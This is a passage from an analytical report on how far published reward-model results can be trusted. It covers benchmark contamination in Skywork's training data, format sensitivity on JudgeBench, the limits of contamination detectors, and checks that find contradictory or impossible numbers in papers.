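Machine-learning researchers reused the same image-classification tests for about a decade, which in the worst case could have caused severe overfitting. To check, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, and ran existing models on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and their advantage was, if anything, larger. Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk the gains of the most recent, most heavily tuned models. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

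Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found a similar result on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Contestants see their scores on one part of a hidden test set, and a second part decides the final ranking. Across more than 100 contests, the two sets of scores mostly agreed, and the exceptions tended to involve small test sets or splits that weren't random. Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) offer part of the explanation. Image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them on the same data amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent tries.

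Reward models also share mistakes because so many are built from the same base models, and this should limit adaptive overfitting in the same way. Other conditions are less favorable than in image classification or on Kaggle. RewardBench 2 has only 1,865 prompts and JudgeBench 620 pairs, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the ImageNet one 50,000. Kaggle hides its test labels and limits daily submissions, but the labels for these benchmarks are public. Image researchers had access to their test labels too, so public labels can't be the whole problem. However, those researchers mostly trained on a fixed set of images and varied the model. Reward-model developers often keep the model and loss function fixed and vary the training data, which gives them a very flexible way to fit a benchmark.

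In Skywork's first paper, Liu and colleagues describe filtering their 80,000 preference pairs again after releasing their models. Training on the 66,000 pairs they kept raised the 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 93.8 to 96.3, and adding back 20,000 pairs from data they had discarded earlier raised it to 96.8. They held these models back for further testing because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. A less cautious developer could have published 96.8 as a new record.

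The second paper's appendix on budgeting gives advice that would make overfitting more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest watching benchmark scores while adding curated data, and stopping when another million pairs adds less than, say, 0.3 points to the average. A single stopping decision leaks little information, but a benchmark used this way is no longer an independent test. Liu and colleagues didn't use benchmark scores to choose their own checkpoints.

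They also found that as reward models improve from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay level, unlike the pattern in image classification. Adaptive overfitting could explain this, but so could differences in the skills the newer benchmarks measure. Nobody seems to have rebuilt RewardBench from its original sources, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet, so there is no direct measurement of adaptive overfitting for reward models.

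### The overlap between RewardBench and Skywork's data

In autumn 2024, Nathan Lambert, the lead author of RewardBench, found that several top models on the leaderboard had trained on prompts that also appeared in the benchmark. The prompts had reached these models through Skywork's dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. Lambert published the evidence and the search script in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

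The script breaks every prompt into runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words (n-grams) and counts the runs that a training prompt and a test prompt share. One shared seven-word run counts as a match. The strongest matches were much longer. One, a request to act as a novelist, had an overlap score of 350, which a shared 59-word passage would produce.

Matches were found for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23 percent of the benchmark. Of these, 233 were mathematics prompts and 297 were programming prompts, with the rest spread over safety and chat. RewardBench uses the same programming problems in six languages, each with 44 to 53 matches, so the 297 matches probably represent only about 50 distinct problems.

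Most of the overlapping training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a public dataset that Skywork had included. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, an empty chat template and let it invent the user's request and the answers. Lambert had not expected data made this way to contain test questions, and suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of them. Some of the overlap may also exist because RewardBench borrowed prompts from sources that had taken them from popular training sets.

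This origin makes an accident much more likely than deliberate cheating. Skywork had also published the dataset, so Lambert could search it. Liu and colleagues described the problem in their paper, removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the rest as version 0.2. They then ran Lambert's script on other datasets.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
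|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Version 0.2 still contains matches for 460 RewardBench prompts, although it is usually called "decontaminated". Removing 92 percent of the matching training prompts reduced the number of affected test prompts by only 32 percent, because many test prompts also matched one of the 445 that remained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the remaining matches and consider them probably harmless.

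Later papers have dropped this qualification. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) calls the RewardBench score of the model trained on version 0.2 "decontaminated" because that version leaves out 4,957 overlapping pairs. It also traces the training data of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the strongest open reward model before Skywork's second series, to version 0.2. Any remaining overlap therefore probably affected that model too.

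### Shared prompts and leaked labels

Lambert's script compares only prompts, not answers. The matching training pairs contain different answers, written by Llama and ranked by another reward model, ArmoRM. Memorizing such a pair would not by itself enable a reward model to identify RewardBench's chosen answer.

A shared prompt can still help a reward model on the test if the training pair shows a correct solution to a math problem, because the model may learn the result and recognize it. The model may also learn something false, since ArmoRM doesn't check solutions and sometimes prefers a wrong one. Prompt overlap is therefore worth investigating, but the number of matches doesn't indicate how many points a model gained from them.

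Preference 700K, the dataset with the most matches, matches 127 more test prompts than Skywork's original data. But when Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Preference 700K, it scored 86.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 after training on Skywork's data.

### Why the retrained models scored higher

Liu and colleagues retrained both of their models on version 0.2. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them, but the RewardBench average rose by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. The second paper reports the same four models' results on other benchmarks.

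| Model | Training data | RewardBench | Its Reasoning category | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Mean of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | original | 92.5 | 96.2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| 8B | version 0.2 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| 27B | original | 93.8 | 96.1 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| 27B | version 0.2 | 94.3 | 98.1 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 71.2 |

Chance could explain the half-point rise. Each score apparently comes from one training run, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured variation at least that large between runs with different seeds. The cleaning evidently didn't make the models better in general, since both scored lower on RewardBench 2 afterward and the smaller one lost seven points on RM-Bench.

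Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences that RewardBench rewards. They left a closer check for later, but their second paper provides some support. In it, they trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets. The model trained on Magpie Ultra had the second-lowest average, at 55.5, and scored only 68.1 on RewardBench, while models trained on three other Magpie datasets scored above 87. Removing thousands of Magpie Ultra pairs could well have helped, although Skywork had used only a selected part of that dataset.

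The training procedure may also have changed. The paper mentions using a small validation set to stop the retraining early, but describes the original training only as two passes through the data. If the original models didn't use early stopping, the comparison measures the combined effect of early stopping and removing the pairs.

The overlap probably didn't put Skywork's model in first place, even with 460 matches remaining. Liu and colleagues also trained on a version without any matching pairs and report "virtually identical" results, though they give no figures and mention some minimal tuning. The scores by category also support this. Mathematics and programming, which make up the Reasoning category, account for 79 percent of the matched test prompts, so a loss should have appeared there, but both models improved.

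### An irrelevant instruction in JudgeBench

The question came up again in July 2025 with Skywork's second series of reward models. Zhilin Wang, who had led work on a rival reward model at Nvidia, argued in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the results looked too good to be true. The new models led on every benchmark, although scores on some of them barely correlate with each other. They also did very well on JudgeBench, whose difficult questions should favor models that can reason at length before answering over reward models, which produce a score in a single step.

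Skywork hadn't released its training data, so Wang couldn't search it for overlaps and tested the finished models instead. The Knowledge category of JudgeBench has 154 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction for the chatbot to repeat the letter of its final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition presumably makes the answer easier for software to find, but it doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then scored five Skywork models again. The last column below converts the published percentages into pairs.

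| Reward model | Original accuracy | After the edit | Net pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second series, Llama 8B, experimental | 80.5 | 66.9 | 21 |
| Second series, Llama 8B, main | 74.7 | 70.1 | 7 |
| Second series, Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 9 |
| First series, Llama 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 8 or 9 |
| First series, Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 9 |

The experimental model, which Wang calls the flagship, lost 13.6 points, while the others lost 4.6 to 5.9. Before the edit it was nine pairs ahead of the main 8B model, and afterwards it was five behind. The only difference in their training data is that the experimental model had about 14 million extra pairs with swapped labels. On this category, any gain from those pairs seems to have depended on the exact format of the test.

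The other four models also lost points. Those in the first series lost five to six, even though they predate JudgeBench, which came out in October 2024, and so can't have trained on its pairs. The edit evidently makes the task somewhat harder for any reward model, perhaps because the five repeated letters show the chatbot's final answer most clearly. About eight points of the experimental model's loss, or 12 pairs, still need a separate explanation.

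The experimental model lost 14 more pairs than the main one. Wang didn't publish results for individual pairs, which are needed to tell whether this excess is larger than chance would produce. If the edit changed verdicts independently in the two models, the difference is statistically significant as long as no more than about 54 verdicts changed in total. At least 28 must have changed to produce the net losses, so a total within that limit is plausible but unconfirmed.

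Even if the excess is real, the test can't show what caused it. The model may have trained on JudgeBench pairs, on other data in the same format, or on data that taught it to rely too heavily on a cleanly stated final answer. Only the first would be contamination with the test set. Wang writes that benchmark data was "possibly (but not definitively)" included in the model's training, and calls the test's design imperfect. The test covers only one category of one benchmark and one developer's models, so it also can't show whether Skywork's models are more sensitive to format than other developers' models.

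The effect on the overall result is limited too. In Skywork's four-category average, a loss of 13.6 points on Knowledge lowers the experimental model's JudgeBench score by 3.4, from 83.4 to 80.0, which is still above the best earlier open reward model's 70.2. The paper's principal claim rests on the main 8B model, which lost no more than the older models did.

Wang also saw a possible sign of contamination in the base models. The Llama 8B reward model beats the one built on Qwen3-8B, a newer language model, by about 6.4 points on average. Wang put the gaps at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those two figures appear to use the experimental model, which had more training data. Between the two models trained on the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. The revised Skywork paper adds a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 language model. This reward model averages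 82.8, compared with 85.8 for Llama and 79.3 for Qwen3. Since a second older model also beats Qwen3, the gap may simply mean that Qwen3 is a weaker starting point for reward models.

### Skywork's account of its decontamination

The revised version of the second paper, which ICLR lists as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, doesn't mention Wang's test, and Skywork doesn't seem to have replied to it elsewhere. According to an appendix, Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with the first user message of any benchmark item. This rule is looser than the seven-word one from 2024, since it would keep a training prompt that shares 12 consecutive words with a test prompt.

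Liu and colleagues then ran a stricter check, looking for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts. They used a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, to separate real copies from common phrases among the new matches, and report that none was a real copy. Alibaba released that model in late July 2025, after Skywork had published its reward models, so at least this review came after publication. The stricter check addresses the most serious concern, copied answers, but outsiders can't repeat it without the data.

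The appendix also reports that about 23 percent of the samples flagged by the 13-word rule were false alarms. Shorter runs are more likely to match by coincidence, so Lambert's seven-word count of 673 probably includes a fair number of false alarms too.

If the 13-word filter worked as described, it narrows the explanations for Wang's result. The sentence that asks for five repeated letters is longer than 13 words and appears throughout the Knowledge category, so the filter should have removed every training pair whose first message contained it, whether or not the question came from JudgeBench. Unless the filter missed some of those pairs, the experimental model must have learned the format from a reworded instruction, a later turn in a conversation, or answers that end in a similar way.

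A dataset can pass a filter based on shared words and still contain the substance of a test. Wang points out that these filters can miss a multiple-choice question if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)", and that any language model can now paraphrase a prompt. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded and translated test questions, which such filters don't catch, and the model matched much larger models on those tests.

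### What outsiders can detect

Wang's test belongs to a common family of methods that compare a model's accuracy on the published version of a question with its accuracy on a rewritten one. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, studied how much such comparisons can reveal about language models that answer questions. They ask each benchmark question in its public wording and in two new wordings that keep the same facts, numbers and answer. For question i, the advantage of the public wording is

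D_i = (1 if the public version is right, otherwise 0) − (share of the new versions that are right).

The average of D_i over the benchmark combines any benefit from having seen the question with any difference in difficulty introduced by the rewriting. That difference in difficulty can be large. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, earlier work found a gap of about 21 points even for models with no known exposure. Opoku and Banahene therefore write new questions that have never been public, reword them in the same way, and use the resulting gap as a control. Wang's test uses the older Skywork models as a similar control.

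Rewriting a question may not remove the benefit of having seen it. Opoku and Banahene trained four language models on the public wording of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with four seeds each. Compared with problems that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A test that compares the two wordings would show only the difference, about 6 points, and miss 76 percent of the effect. The 95 percent interval for the missed share runs from 50 to 113 percent, so such a test might detect none of the effect.

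An audit of five open models on two public benchmarks found no sign that the public wording gave them an advantage. According to the paper, this result is only weak evidence about contamination in general. The rule for declaring contamination was also conservative, flagging an artificial ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 percent of audits.

The 76 percent figure comes from models that write out answers to mathematics problems, and it may differ for reward models, which choose between two given answers. But the same reasoning applies to Wang's test, because the edit left the questions and the substance of the answers unchanged. A reward model that had learned the right answers from leaked data would keep that advantage. The small losses of the main 8B model are therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean.

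Other methods also have limits, as Opoku and Banahene describe. Membership inference uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a given text was in its training data, but Fu and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that it can do no better than guessing on text from a language model's initial training. Dekoninck and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can evade several published detectors with little effort. A 2024 test by Oren and colleagues does offer a statistical guarantee. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's examples in their published order than in a shuffled one, which would be unlikely if the model had never seen the file.

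This last test would be hard to use on reward models. It requires the probability that the model assigns to a text, but developers such as Skywork replace the part of the language model that produces those probabilities with one that returns a single score. Preference training also usually shuffles the pairs, so a reward model could learn the label of every pair in a benchmark without learning their order in the file.

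Writing new questions avoids the need to detect leaks. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the new problems fell by up to 8 percent for some families of language models and hardly fell for others. RewardBench 2 can provide a similar check for reward models released around the same time as the benchmark, because Malik and colleagues used new human-written prompts instead of reusing prompts from existing tests.

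RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, a month before Skywork's second series of reward models and after most of the work on the series' data. On RewardBench 2, the main 8B model leads the best earlier open reward model in Liu and colleagues' table by 7.4 points. Its leads on five older benchmarks range from 9.8 to 19.0 points, excluding the original RewardBench, where scores were already close to the maximum. Contamination or adaptive overfitting would produce a smaller lead on the newest test, although a point doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark. Still, 7.4 points is more than twice the minimum detectable difference, so reused or leaked questions are unlikely to account for all of the model's advantage. RewardBench 2 can't provide the same support for a reward model released in December 2026, because the benchmark's questions and labels have now been public for 18 months.

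## Ablations and tables that contradict the claims they support

Leaked test questions are hard to detect without the training data, but some errors are visible in the paper itself. The text may misdescribe a table, two tables may give different values for the same quantity, or a table may contain a number that the stated test size can't produce. Readers need at most a calculator to look for these conflicts. They matter most in ablations, which usually provide the evidence for a paper's explanation of why its model does well.

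### What an ablation can prove

An ablation removes or swaps one component of a system and measures how the score changes. The change shows the component's contribution only if everything else stayed the same and the change is larger than the noise between training runs.

In Skywork's first paper, Liu and colleagues compare training on their 80,000 selected preference pairs with training on the full pool of 378,000. The 27-billion-parameter model scores 93.8 with the smaller set and 92.6 with the full pool. They write that two passes through the larger set match the number of training updates used for the smaller one. That can't be right, because they also made two passes through the smaller set. The model trained on the full pool therefore received about 4.6 times as many updates, so the 1.2-point gain can't be credited to selection alone.

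A coding error can also undermine an ablation without showing up in the results. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, describe one in their own project, which trains software agents to assign electric cars to charging stations. They wanted to compare a reward formula before and after a fix. Part of the fix limited rewards to between −2 and +1, but the code applied that limit to both versions, so the "before" version already included part of the fix.

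Moumni and colleagues reanalyzed the ablation and found that none of its 24 comparisons was significant after Holm's correction. No comparison could have been significant with only seven pairs of runs, because the smallest two-sided p-value their test can produce is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, and Holm's correction requires the smallest of the 24 p-values to be at most 0.002. They rightly treat the result as insufficient evidence, not as evidence that the fix had no effect.

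Even in a clean ablation, a component may not have one fixed effect. In Skywork's second paper, Liu and colleagues repeated eight rounds of data curation without human guidance. They trained one set of reward models only on the pairs that passed the filter and another set on those pairs plus rejected pairs with their labels swapped.

| Training data after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without | Difference |
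|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 79.0 | 74.2 | 4.8 |
| Filtered pairs plus swapped pairs | 83.0 | 74.5 | 8.5 |

The paper cites a gap of 8 to 9 points as evidence that human guidance helps. Without label swapping the gap is 4.8 points, which is an equally valid measure of what human guidance adds. Label swapping adds 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it, so the effect of each component depends on the other.

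These data ablations use the same benchmarks as the paper's headline comparison, except RewardBench 2, which came out later, so they show what raises scores on those benchmarks. If curation made the training data more similar to the tests without improving the reward model in general, the headline and ablation scores would both rise.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. People checked a random sample of the labels that the final filter had kept or swapped, and agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the swaps. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71 and 60 percent. This is better evidence for the filter than another benchmark average, provided the people checking the labels hadn't also helped create the filter's training data.

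### A loss function that leads by 0.075 points

Liu and colleagues write in the introduction to Skywork's first paper that the plain Bradley-Terry loss "consistently outperforms alternative approaches". Their evidence is an ablation in which they trained the 27-billion-parameter model with eight losses and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Loss | Change from plain Bradley-Terry | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
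|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| With temperature | divides the score gap by a constant | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Focal | gives hard pairs more weight | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | also discourages near ties | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Hinge | stops once the gap is large enough | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 93.3 |
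| Tempered log | changes the curve of the penalty | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Margin MSE | pulls the gap toward a fixed size | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | rates each answer separately | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 87.6 |

The plain loss ranks second in Chat, fourth in Chat Hard, tied for fifth in Safety and seventh in Reasoning. Its mean is 0.1 points higher than that of the version with temperature, or 0.075 when calculated from the category scores. It has the higher mean only because of Chat, where it leads by 1.5 points, or about five of the 358 pairs. The version with temperature scores higher in the other three categories, and would lead by about four pairs overall if all 2,985 RewardBench pairs counted equally.

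The paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points between reward models that differed only in the seed, so the order of the top few losses could easily change with another run. Most of the alternatives also have an extra setting, such as the margin size, but the paper's description of the losses gives no values for these settings.

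The same paper later states only that none of the alternatives "consistently outperformed the baseline", which the table does support. Choosing the plain loss is sensible because it is simpler and nothing in the table clearly beats it. The table also gives a good reason to avoid cross-entropy, which scores six points lower, but it doesn't show that the plain loss is better than the version with temperature.

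### Sentences that don't match their tables

Liu and colleagues removed the training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench and write that the retrained models scored higher in every category except Chat. That is true of the 8-billion-parameter model, whose Chat score fell by 1.1 points. But the 27-billion-parameter model's Chat score rose by 0.3 points, and its Chat Hard score fell by 1.5.

The slip doesn't affect the argument it appears in, since both averages rose. But it hides that the retrained model scores 89.9 on Chat Hard and so loses a distinction the paper had emphasized earlier, when it called the 27-billion-parameter model the only one to score above 90.

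A wrong digit in the second paper matters more. Liu and colleagues single out INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B to show that older reward models favor well-formatted answers. They report a 36-point gap between its Normal and Hard scores on RM-Bench, but their table gives 80.0 and 54.0, a gap of 26. A 36-point gap would make INF-ORM the most style-sensitive of the nine older models in the table. At 26 points, it ranks fourth, and Skywork's own earlier 27-billion-parameter model has the largest gap, at 29.8. The broader point about older models still holds, but INF-ORM is a poor example of it.

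According to the same passage, the new Skywork models beat all the older ones at all three difficulty levels. Only two of the eight do, the main Llama 8B model and its experimental variant. The model built on Qwen3-8B, for example, scores 91.9 on Easy, and three of the older models score higher. The statement would be correct if it were about Skywork's best models, which the paper's main claim is based on.

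The text and a table also give different figures for how much human curation helps, probably because only the table's figure includes a further step called adaptive retrieval. The text reports a gain of 2.3 points over the starting model, while a table in the next subsection shows 3.2 points, from 71.0 to 74.2. Adaptive retrieval shows the language models that label data some similar examples labelled by people. It adds 0.9 points, which would account for the exact difference. The experiment in the table kept the other components of the final method, which should include retrieval, but the paper doesn't confirm this explanation.

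In the table, the gain from "human curation" varies with the help annotators received. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes written by language models, such as the type of task and what a good answer should contain, and reached 3.2 only when they could also use search engines and leading language models. Each version used a different subset of the data, and Liu and colleagues had found beforehand that reward models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is therefore too small to interpret, so the table supports only curation by people with AI assistance.

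### Two tables, two sets of scores

An appendix to the second paper reports a test of whether Skywork's training data also work well with other base models. It compares two new Skywork reward models with two from other teams, but the scores it gives for the other teams' models differ from those in the paper's full results table.

| Benchmark | GRM-gemma2-2B, full results | GRM-gemma2-2B, appendix comparison | BTRM-Qwen2-7B, full results | BTRM-Qwen2-7B, appendix comparison |
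|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 88.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| PPE human | 59.7 | 55.4 | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| PPE correctness | 58.5 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| RMB | 68.0 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 66.2 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| JudgeBench | 63.5 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Mean | 66.3 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 67.2 |

Only the RewardBench 2 scores match. The largest difference is 8.7 points, for the Qwen model on RMB. The differences are too numerous to be typing errors, and Liu and colleagues don't explain them. Different software settings or model versions could be the cause.

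The appendix's main conclusion holds with either set of scores. Skywork's reward model averages 74.0, which is 7.7 or 8.2 points ahead of the rival built on the same small Gemma model. The choice of table can matter more on individual benchmarks. On JudgeBench, Skywork's lead over that rival is 6.5 points in the full results and 0.6 in the appendix comparison.

The paper presents the Qwen comparison as a direct test of the training data, but Skywork's model uses Qwen2.5-7B, while the rival model's name indicates that it uses the older Qwen2. Some of Skywork's lead of 8.2 or 10.3 points may therefore come from a better base model.

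INF-ORM also appears in both tables, and its scores differ only on RM-Bench, where it gets 73.8 in the appendix and 75.4 in the other table. INF-ORM's average in the full results is also 73.8, so someone probably copied the average into the wrong column. The wrong value makes the appendix's average for INF-ORM 0.3 points too low.

### Numbers that the test size can't produce

Psychologists have developed tools to find impossible numbers without access to a study's data. One of them, statcheck, extracts test results from a paper and recalculates each p-value from the other figures reported with it. In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported running it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers contained at least one p-value that didn't match, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed a conclusion about significance. In a later comparison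 with manual checks, statcheck classified between 96.2 and 99.9 percent of results correctly, depending on its settings. It is of little use for reward-model papers because they seldom report significance tests.

Another check, called GRIM, carries over much better. Nick Brown and James Heathers published it in 2017 to test whether reported averages of whole numbers are possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.48 is impossible. Of the 71 psychology papers they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 papers, received nine datasets and found at least one error in each.

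The same logic applies to accuracy. A model that gets k of n pairs right has an accuracy of

100 × k / n percent,

where k is a whole number. There are 1,001 possible percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0, and a test with n pairs can produce at most n + 1 of them. A randomly chosen figure would therefore pass the check about n/1,000 of the time. The check is strict for a category with 56 pairs and useless for all 2,985 pairs of RewardBench together.

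Attila Fazekas and György Kovács extended the idea to other machine-learning scores, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes their software for the task. Suppose a safety filter reviews 100 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones. A paper reports that the filter caught 80 percent of the harmful answers, passed 95 percent of the harmless ones and was right 93 percent of the time overall. The first two figures imply about 80 + 285 = 365 correct decisions out of 400, or 91 percent, so the reported 93 percent is impossible even after allowing for rounding.

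The software automates this kind of reasoning for 20 common scores, but for only four of them when a paper reports averages over several datasets, according to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023). Similar tests had earlier exposed systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. An impossible score can mean that someone mistyped a number or that the researchers evaluated their system differently from how they described.

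Skywork's JudgeBench results nearly all pass this kind of check. In their second paper, Liu and colleagues report 16 systems' accuracies in the benchmark's four categories, and 63 of the 64 percentages correspond to a whole number of pairs. The exception is the Math score of 83.4 for OpenAI's o3-mini at low effort. Getting 46 of 56 pairs right gives 82.1 percent and 47 gives 83.9, so 83.4 is probably a typing error for 83.9. Correcting it would raise o3-mini's average from 74.8 to 74.9 and change no rankings.

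### The critics' tables

Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* tested Skywork's models on the 154 Knowledge pairs from JudgeBench. Eight of the ten accuracies in the results table are possible with 154 pairs, but 58.5 and 53.0 are not. The nearest possible values are 58.4 for the first, and 52.6 and 53.2 for the second. Half credit for ties wouldn't produce either figure.

The error doesn't weaken Wang's argument. Both figures belong to Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model, which served as a comparison. Even if each figure is off by a whole pair, that model lost at most about 6.5 points when Wang removed the irrelevant instruction. The experimental model that Wang suspected of overfitting lost 13.6 points, and both of its accuracies pass the check.

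Anand's audit of what papers disclose about their AI-judge evaluations gives the sample size for its main table as 92 papers in the caption but 227 in the text. The GRIM test shows that 227 is correct, since all six percentages are possible with 227 papers and none is possible with 92. For example, the share of papers that say whether they repeated their evaluation is 19.8 percent, which is 45 of 227. With 92 papers, the nearest possible figures are 19.6 and 20.7 percent.

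The caption is probably left over from an earlier draft. Anand mentions a smaller sample of 120 papers, in which 20.7 percent of the eligible papers reported on repetition and 45.7 percent reported uncertainty. Those percentages match 19 and 42 out of 92. The margin of error on the 19.8 percent is about 5 points if the base is 227 papers and 8 if it is 92, but the finding that most papers leave out this information holds with either base.

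The abstract is more misleading than the caption. It describes an audit of 628 papers, but Anand drew a sample from a list of 628 and did not audit them all. The abstract's figures for repetition, 16.7 and 20.0 percent, come from a check of 30 papers, in which a person counted five that reported it and the software counted six. The result from all 227 papers is similar, so the finding stands. But a reader of the abstract would think the percentages came from about 20 times as many papers as they did.

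### How common errors are

Errors are common in published machine-learning research. In 2019, Martin Shepperd and colleagues reported demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers about predicting software defects. The most common error was a set of scores that no single set of predictions could produce.

Language models have since made much larger counts possible. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicted a table, and another tried to filter out false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54.0 percent were mathematical and 9.3 percent, or about four for every ten papers, were in tables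 and figures, including conflicts with the text.

Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. The false alarms often came from unusual notation or from software misreading the PDF. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60.0 percent of them. These rates imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. That estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and because the precision check used only papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

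Most of the mistakes were minor. For instance, one paper gave the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in another, one mathematical error invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The reviewers labeled 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious and the checker labeled 76, but only 62 mistakes got the label from both. Counts of all mistakes are therefore more reliable than counts of serious ones.

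Bianchi and colleagues also made a mistake of the kind they were counting. They write in their abstract that the checker can correctly fix 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identifies. According to their results, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right. The correct fixes make up 75.8 percent of the proposed fixes but only 65.4 percent of the confirmed mistakes. This overstates the checker's ability to repair papers but does not affect the error counts.

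AI checkers still vary widely in how many errors they find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have done well.

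### When an inconsistency should lower trust

When a paper contains conflicting values, it is better to recheck its claim with each value than to reject the paper, because these errors are so common that rejecting every paper with one would leave very few. If the claim holds either way, the inconsistency can be treated as a typing error, whatever caused it. This is the case for the 83.4 in Skywork's JudgeBench table, the two odd figures in Wang's table and the caption in Anand's paper.

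A claim that holds with only one of two conflicting values is unsupported until the authors explain the conflict or publish results for individual items. Skywork's choice of INF-ORM as the most striking case of style bias is unsupported for this reason. So is any claim about how far its small Gemma model leads the rival on JudgeBench, because the lead could be 0.6 or 6.5 points. When no values conflict but the text claims more than its table shows, as with the claim about the Bradley-Terry loss, readers should rely on the table.

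Even harmless errors can be informative if they all favor the same side. The errors in Skywork's tables go in both directions; the appendix scores make one rival look better on average than the full results do, and another look worse. But the text's claims about the plain loss, INF-ORM's 36-point gap and the new models' lead at every difficulty level all make Skywork's work look stronger than the tables do. That is a reason to rely on the numbers in these papers more than on the descriptions of them, even without suspecting bad faith.

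## What cannot be checked when code, data or weights are withheld

Readers can spot a wrong digit or an impossible percentage from the paper alone, but to check whether a model achieves its reported score, and why, they need the developer to release material such as code, data or weights. Each kind of material allows different checks.

| Released material | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't tell |
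|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | rerun the score, try new or altered questions | whether the model trained on the test |
| Training data | search for test questions, inspect the labels | whether the data caused the gain |
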